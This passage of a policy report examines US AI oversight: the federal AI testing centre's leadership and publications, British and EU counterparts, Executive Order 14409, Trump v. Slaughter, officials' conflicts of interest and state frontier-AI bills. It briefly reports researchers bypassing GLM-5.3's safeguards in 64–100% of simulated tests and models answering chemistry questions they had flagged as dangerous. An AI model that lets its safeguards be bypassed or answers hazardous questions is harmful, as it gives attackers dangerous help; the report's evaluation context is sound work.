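His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, and asked Lutnick to explain. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of the centre since Fall left, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

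### The reports that stopped and the ones that didn't

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Trump had just signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help later researchers, and that the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown American businesses which models to avoid.

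The centre has continued to publish some research, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described it in November as having stopped. Its list of publications at NIST includes assessments of three Chinese models after June, the last on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre also asked on 24 November for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives a person with a task.

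But every model assessment on the list since June is of a Chinese model. American models appear for comparison. For example, NIST rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The public can therefore read government testers' assessment of Z.ai's latest model but not of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

The centre's assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing them.

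Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. Still, these publications provide little evidence of regulatory independence, because a finding that a Chinese model is dangerous is unlikely to annoy the American industry or the president. A report criticizing an American model that the White House had praised would be better evidence.

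### Closer to the president

The centre's managers have changed along with its directors. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

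In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and bioweapons, and alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these posts. Others argue that working near the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

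The dispute over Mythos and Fable lends the optimists some support. The centre was further from the White House then, and its tests seem to have had little influence. An office without legal powers relies on persuasion, so its staff need to meet the people they are trying to persuade.

More money is less likely, because Congress sets the centre's appropriation and its incoming Democratic majorities may be reluctant to fund an office they regard as the president's. The informality is also a problem in itself, because if a tester writes that a model is dangerous and a White House official softens the wording before the president reads it, there may be no record of the change.

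Developers also have reason to want a clearer process. In a letter released in August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), senators gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards for limiting access to advanced models. They argued that companies and their customers need to know the rules, and that clear standards would still let the government act quickly on genuine risks.

### Attempts to put the centre into law

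In June the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to give the centre a statutory basis. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, sponsored the bill. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Transformer reports another obstacle, a House rule that prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Roll Call reported that he also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

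The bill would not guarantee the centre a larger budget, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year. It also would not oblige developers to cooperate. It calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main job is to promote business. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before 3 January.

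### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI does, but it has far more money. DSIT, the British science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. £60 million is about $80 million (at $1.33 to the pound), eight times CAISSI's annual $10 million. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISSI, because it uses the 2025–26 figure of £66 million and adds about $5 million a year to CAISSI's budget from a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

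The institute, usually called UK AISI, is also closer to senior decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tests leading AI systems before release and has more than £15 million for research grants.

The British institute has a visible record. Its testers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through 95 narrow hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. They found it was among the strongest models they had tested and the second to complete one of the simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Transformer reviewed the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credited the American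 centre with any.

The comparison is suggestive, but the developers write those documents, and American testers may have shared classified findings. Britain's lead may also shrink. At 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about as much as £57 million does in 2026–27, while the number of models to test grows.

The European AI Office has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine developers, including those that refuse access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

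| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10m a year, plus about $5m a year from a loan | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year | €46.5m set aside to establish it |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total (Transformer) | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Pay | Just under $200,000 at most for most federal employees | £65,000 to £145,000 in technical job advertisements | From a little over €4,000 a month for contract specialists hired in 2024, before allowances |
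| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months of enforcement is too little to judge it by. Before then, the office's main product was a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and most large developers signed. The office's technical capacity is less certain than its authority. In 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring outside experts is sensible for a new office, but its staff still need to know enough to notice when a contractor is wrong.

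Pay is a problem for all three. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs starting at $315,000 a year, before shares. Governments can't match that, so they recruit people who want to serve the public or gain experience, and some of those who come for the experience will soon leave for a developer. Britain's separate technical pay scale narrows the gap and may explain part of the institute's lead in staff. CAISI has still kept some excellent people, including Paul Christiano.

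### How long laws take

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after GLM-5.2. The American centre's assessment took up 22 of those days. Laws take far longer, and the last column of the table shows how many new models a developer would release at Z.ai's pace between each law's proposal and its entry into force.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Months | Releases at one every 59 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
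| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 2 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 (due) | 22 | 11 |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 26 |
| EU AI Act: power to fine their developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 32 |

California took longer than SB 53's own timeline suggests, because the bill followed a stricter one, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from SB 1047's introduction gives 23 months. AI can change while a law is being written, as happened in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter for them to a law they were already negotiating.

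Dangerous abilities can also spread within these intervals. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and released it only to selected defenders. Within five months, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly for its hacking ability. Of the laws in the table, only China's took effect less than five months after it was proposed.

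Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because a law that requires developers to test each new model and report serious incidents needn't change when the next model comes out. Details such as which tests count, or how much computing power makes a model subject to the law, go out of date quickly. The AI Act lets the Commission update its computing threshold without a new statute. Delegating in this way allows legislators to be slow if the agency is quick and well informed, but it works much less well if the agency is weak.

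### Using AI to catch up

Officials could try to use AI to close the gap, though the evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool, Consult, to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. An agency that receives thousands of comments on a proposed AI rule could save weeks with such a tool.

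Results for general office work are less clear. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over a similar period and found no good evidence that staff became more productive. Employees at the US Food and Drug Administration told CNN in 2025 that the agency's new assistant, Elsa, sometimes cited studies that did not exist. These findings involve older models, and current ones are much more capable, but a regulator still has to check the output.

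The tools also come from companies with a stake in the rules. Elsa reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude, and CAISSI relies on industry for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the centre. It contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

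That is useful knowledge, and CAISI might not have been able to afford the work alone. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said that government has to make the policy decisions and that Scale withholds the questions so that developers can't train their models on them. But Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the questions. To remove the doubt, CAISI could write some of the questions itself and not share them with Scale.

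Holt could use AI in a similar way, with a check that doesn't depend on the supplier. Suppose she has logs from 10,000 test runs, and each takes a person 20 minutes to read, or more than 3,300 hours in total. An AI system from a different developer sorts them and marks 9,000 as harmless. Her staff then read 300 of those, chosen at random, which takes 100 hours. If they find no break-ins, they can be about 95% confident that the system missed break-ins in no more than 1% of the 9,000, or 90 logs. If one break-in would be enough to stop the release, her staff will have to read many more.

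## Presidential control of regulators and officials' own financial interests

A well-funded testing office is of limited use if its director can be fired for reporting an unwelcome result. From 1935, the courts allowed Congress to guard against this by limiting the reasons for which a president could dismiss certain regulators. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for commissions that make and enforce rules, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

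### What the Court decided

The model for these commissions was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners who served seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. A president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

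Franklin Roosevelt ignored that limit in 1933 and fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who stood in the way of his New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. The justices accepted that a president could dismiss purely executive officers at will, but they thought the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts by filling in the details of a general law and judging individual cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this understanding, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

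The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that later rulings narrowed the 1935 decision. The decision still protected the FTC when President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

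Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the constitutional text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that the president cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove subordinates because they use the president's power. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts considered all of this executive work, so the Court held the commissioners' protection from removal unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

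The majority left room for some independent bodies. Congress may still create them to help with its own work if they exercise no executive power. The Federal Reserve may also be an exception, because it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that passage. In a separate 5–4 ruling, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her job while her lawsuit continues, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That ruling was narrow. The administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

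Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had agreed on such agencies for well over a century. Presidents already influenced the commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. She also found no principle behind the exception for the Federal Reserve. If the founders knew that politics could corrupt decisions about money, she saw no reason Congress could not apply the same lesson to nuclear power or chemical safety.

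### Consequences for an AI commission

A commission that licensed frontier models, wrote binding rules or fined developers would have the same kinds of power as the FTC, so a president could dismiss its members at will. A body that only investigated models and reported to Congress might keep its independence, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model.

A president can now take control of a commission much faster. When five members serve evenly staggered seven-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months. Under the old rule, a new president who inherited five hostile members would have waited roughly three to four years to appoint a majority, unless some resigned. Now a president with two allies on the commission can fire the other three members and leave their seats empty. Party-balance requirements do little to prevent this. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two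 commissioners, both Republicans.

The ruling concerned people who run agencies. A specialist like Marian Holt would still have civil service protection if she worked at a lower level, though she might soon lose it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that the administration had moved tens of thousands more positions into a category with weaker job security. It had also extended White House review of major regulations to many independent agencies.

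Gorsuch worried about the broad powers to write rules and judge cases that Congress had already given these commissions. Congress may have granted those powers because it expected the commissions to be independent, but the president now controls them. Taking the powers back could require two-thirds of both chambers, because a president would probably veto the bill. An AI statute would carry the same risk, so legislators writing one in 2027 should expect this president and every later one to control whatever powers they create.

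### Who should control a regulator

Supporters of presidential control say that voters can hold a president responsible, but not a commission. If five commissioners with seven-year terms allowed a dangerous model onto the market, voters could not remove any of them. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A president can also act in an afternoon, which matters when a developer plans to release a model in ten days.

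Shielding regulators from the president also leaves them exposed to other pressures. The majority cited a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor, arguing that such agencies tend to become more responsive to Congress. For an AI commission, that would mean more influence for the committee chairs whom AI super PACs try to win over. The Court's 1935 decision also protected partisan appointees as well as honest specialists. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey himself owed his seat largely to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated.

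But a presidential election is a crude way to judge one regulatory decision. A voter who dislikes a president's decision to allow a particular model's release may still prefer that president on taxes, abortion and war. A president in a second term cannot run for re-election. The benefits of rushing a model out, such as investment and rising share prices, also tend to arrive before the harms.

Presidents face a similar temptation with central banks, because low interest rates can help them before an election and cause inflation after it. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This correlation may not be causal, since countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to make their central banks independent. Outsiders can also judge a central bank by the inflation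 rate, which is published regularly, but they have no similar measure for an AI regulator. An AI commission insulated from the president would therefore be harder to hold accountable than a central bank.

The argument from accountability is most convincing when the public can see what the president has done. If a president overrules a published finding that a model is dangerous, voters and journalists can judge the decision. They can't when both the finding and the standard behind it are classified, as they are in the main federal process for assessing frontier models.

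### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It sets up a voluntary process with four steps:

1. Agencies build classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) administers them.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", which means that its hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. The NSA's director decides, in collaboration with officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.
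3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other outside partner receives it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that agencies had until 1 August to define a covered model. The think tank IAPS had said that the order left unanswered the important question of how to decide which models qualify. Thirty days is a useful amount of time, longer than CAISSI took to assess GLM-5.2.

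The order expressly gives officials no power to license or block a model. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the order's review periods and partner lists could become requirements in practice. Developers have reason to expect this after the Commerce Department took Mythos and Fable offline, and a company that sells to the government may not want to be the only one that refuses a review.

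The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100 hacking tasks and a model completes 58. The director could lower the threshold to 55 after seeing the score, and outsiders would learn only that the model was covered. The director could also raise the threshold to spare a company the president favoured. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises that developers can do little to challenge the label, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

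Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. The tasks may include working attacks or unpatched flaws. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments could infer which techniques most worry the NSA. The agency is a natural choice to design the tests because it employs many of the government's best hackers.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks from the public, but they don't explain why nobody outside the deciding agencies should check the results. The federation suggests having the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. But because they depend on the Pentagon, they would be better protected from industry than from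 the president.

The order provides no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and this secrecy is harder to defend. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is commercially valuable. Without published criteria, a competitor can't tell whether a company received the model because it runs a power grid or because it has connections in the White House. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what each partner does.

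### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further voluntary agreement at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *AISN #83*, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

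Each company that signed the accord promised to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to test them, and form a committee of its own board to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories thought it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Amodei signed for Anthropic but said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

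Less is known about who will check that the companies keep their promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. He also planned to name an overseer within days, after consulting the industry, which would give the companies a say in who supervises them. On the day of the accord, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and enforcement were unclear. Two weeks later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His employer, the Cato Institute, generally prefers self-regulation to new laws.

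A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, and a developer that advertised an independent audit but never commissioned one would be a plausible target. After *Slaughter*, though, the president can fire the commissioners who would bring that case at any time. State attorneys general are a useful alternative because they could sue under state consumer protection laws, unless Congress pre-empts those laws for AI.

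### The rules on private interests

The more control a president has over regulators, the more it matters what the president and their appointees own. American conflict-of-interest law varies greatly by office.

| | Public disclosure of holdings | Duty to step aside from decisions that affect them |
|---|---|---|
| President and vice-president | Yes | None under the criminal conflict-of-interest law |
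| Senior agency officials | Yes | Yes, unless they have a waiver or the stake is very small |
| Members of Congress | Yes | No criminal law, and each chamber largely leaves it to the member |
| Federal judges | Yes | Yes, even for a single share |

A judge who owns one share of Nvidia must withdraw from a lawsuit against the company, but a senator who owns $1 million of its shares may vote on whether it can sell chips to China.

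Section 208 of the federal criminal code, the main statute for agency officials, bars them from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which they are discussing a job. If Holt's husband owned $50,000 of the developer's shares, she would break this law by ruling on its model, even if her decision was correct and her motives honest. The statute does not cover adult children, although a separate ethics regulation would require her to consider whether a close relative's stake made her look partial. The statute also does not cover very broad policy, so an official may be free to help write a national AI strategy while holding shares that would bar them from judging one company's model.

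An official with a financial conflict of interest can step aside from the matter or sell the asset. Most full-time officials who have to sell can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Alternatively, the person responsible for the appointment can grant a waiver if the stake is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. The White House therefore decides whether its own advisers have serious conflicts.

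Disclosure helps outsiders check officials' financial interests, but officials report values only in wide bands. The top band for assets that belong only to a spouse is "over $1,000,000", so a spouse's $2 million stake in a frontier developer would look the same as a $2 billion stake.

A conflict of interest may be lawful and an allegation may be false, so neither is proof of misconduct. Misconduct was proven in the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who negotiated contracts with Boeing. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy for discussing a job at Boeing while she was still handling its business, and she later admitted favouring the company. She went to prison for nine months. The best-known disputes about AI have produced no comparable admission or conviction.

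### Share trading in Congress

The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress from trading on private information they learn through their work. They must report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, but the usual penalty for a late report is $200. In the law's first 13 years, federal prosecutors charged no member under it. Richard Burr, then a senator, sold up to $1.7 million of shares in February 2020, shortly before the market crashed at the start of the pandemic. He said he had relied on public news reports, and the Justice Department closed its investigation without charges.

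Research on whether members of Congress profit from what they know is mixed. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that shares senators bought in the 1990s beat the market by about 12 percentage points a year. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2013) found that members' portfolios did slightly worse than the market between 2004 and 2008. Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou (2025) reported that after members became party leaders, their investments did far better than those of similar colleagues, though only a small number of leaders trade shares. None of these studies settles whether shareholdings affect votes, because members whose shares perform badly have as much reason as anyone to protect them.

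The most famous trades in AI chip stocks were made by Paul Pelosi, an investor married to Nancy Pelosi, who was then speaker of the House. In June 2022 he exercised options to buy 20,000 Nvidia shares while Congress was negotiating the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion to support chip manufacturing. On 26 July, two days before the House passed the bill, he sold 25,000 Nvidia shares at a loss of about $341,000. The speaker's office said that she owned no shares and hadn't known about his trades beforehand. Spouses may trade legally, the bill's progress was public, and Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, so it had less to gain than companies with factories. Prosecutors never charged either of them. The conflict of interest was lawful, but it increased support in both parties for a ban on trading.

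In January 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would stop members from buying individual shares but let them keep those they already owned. A stricter bipartisan proposal would make them sell their existing shares. This matters for AI because a ban on new purchases alone would leave most of the conflict of interest in place for a member who bought Nvidia shares in 2020.

### An AI adviser with a waiver

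David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argued for looser limits on chip exports and pressed for federal law to override state AI laws. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

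Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Section 208 still applied to him, but the White House gave him waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. In them, the White House wrote that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings, and concluded that the rest were too small to affect his judgement. The public filings did not show what his remaining stakes were worth, so outsiders could not check that conclusion.

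Sacks called the newspaper's report baseless, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The waivers made this conflict lawful too, unless it turns out that he gave the White House false information or went beyond what they allowed. He left the post in March 2026 to become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

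### Chips for the Emirates

The most serious allegations concern the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the Trump administration reached a preliminary agreement that could let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, some for the Emirati AI company G42. The Biden administration had restricted such sales, partly because it feared the technology would reach China. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

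Sheikh Tahnoon also had business with the president's family. Two weeks before the chip agreement, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, announced that an Emirati fund he chairs would use World Liberty's digital dollars to make a $2 billion investment. A company that issues digital dollars can keep the interest on the money behind them, which would be $80 million a year on $2 billion at 4%. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors backed by the sheikh had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. About $187 million of that was due to go to Trump family companies.

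The president is exempt from section 208. The Constitution forbids officeholders to accept payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent, but lawyers disagree about whether that covers ordinary business deals. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels during his first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on the question. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, is not exempt from section 208. Whether he complied with it depends on what he still owned and whether any decision he took part in would directly affect those holdings.

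Trump said he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither he nor Steve Witkoff was involved in the sale, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The New York Times investigated the two agreements of May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The payments are well documented, but the claim that they secured the chips is still an allegation.

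Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, opened an inquiry in February 2026 but could not compel anyone to answer, because his party was in the minority. From January, Democrats will chair the House committees and can subpoena the company's records and officials' messages about the chip talks. If they found evidence of a crime, they would have to refer it to the Justice Department, whose leaders the president can dismiss.

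## What legislatures have passed when industry and voters wanted different things

Industry lobbying has stopped or weakened some AI laws and failed against others. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation of when business wins, based on his study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed takeover law, so politicians gained little by learning about it and let managers make most of the rules. He attributed the managers' influence more to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than to campaign donations.

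*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes Pepper Culpepper's conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In March 2013, for example, 67.9% of Swiss voters approved an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries that business had opposed. Public attention takes away much of an industry's advantage, but business can still win. Swiss companies defeated an inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave, and German banks got EU capital rules loosened after persuading small firms and unions that strict rules would make credit scarce.

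The theory predicts that AI bills will move towards what developers want when few voters are following them, and that developers will lose more often when many are. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that business is weaker when companies disagree, as Anthropic often has with OpenAI's allies.

These predictions are hard to test fairly because nobody records how many voters follow a particular bill. A researcher might call an issue salient just because industry lost. Poll results that stay about the same when the question is reworded are one independent sign of salience, since people who know a bill well are harder to sway.

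### California's two attempts

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In August, after objections from Anthropic and others, legislators removed a state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false safety statements from the bill, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

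Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills, including some on deepfakes, which are much easier for voters to understand.

Polls on SB 1047 gave very different results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber's question mentioned state bureaucrats, fines for small start-ups and jobs leaving California, but not the bill's $100 million threshold. The 42-point gap in support suggests that most people had no firm opinion. The bill caused an uproar among engineers and investors but was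 a quiet issue for most voters, so its veto fits the theory.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, drawing on the work of experts Newsom had convened. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but lets them decide whether to release a model. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill and several trade associations opposed it. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047.

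SB 53 fits the pattern less well. Few voters were following it, yet California imposed legal duties that much of the industry opposed. Part of the explanation is that the industry was divided and the leading developers already published safety policies, so compliance would cost them little. Even so, a developer can now be fined for breaking a promise.

### New York's late rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Governors there often agree to sign a bill in exchange for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes the following year. The governor's staff and the bill's sponsors negotiate these in private, while lobbyists press both sides.

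Technology companies and investors used those six months to push for a weaker law, and Leading the Future began its campaign against Alex Bores, one of the sponsors. Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53. The final deal removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The sponsors kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and secured the creation of an oversight office.

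The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the later laws with the draft that House members released in June 2026.

| Text | Forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
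| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, after the governor's changes | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but requires independent audits | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| House draft, June 2026 | No, but requires independent audits | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |

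A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so New York's fines may matter mainly for the publicity they bring.

The RAISE Act is the best evidence for the theory's first prediction, because legislators publicly voted for the strict version and the weaker one came out of private talks. Hochul argued, reasonably, that similar rules in New York and California would spare companies from complying with two systems. But that argument applies less well to the fines, since different penalties don't make two laws harder to obey.

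At least one legislature has gone further than the weakest existing state law. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315 with the audits that California had dropped, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages. Several large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no.

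After a few weeks of little opposition, governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium on state AI laws, as did child-safety groups and Nashville musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against imitating their voices. Senators tried a five-year version, then voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium altogether.

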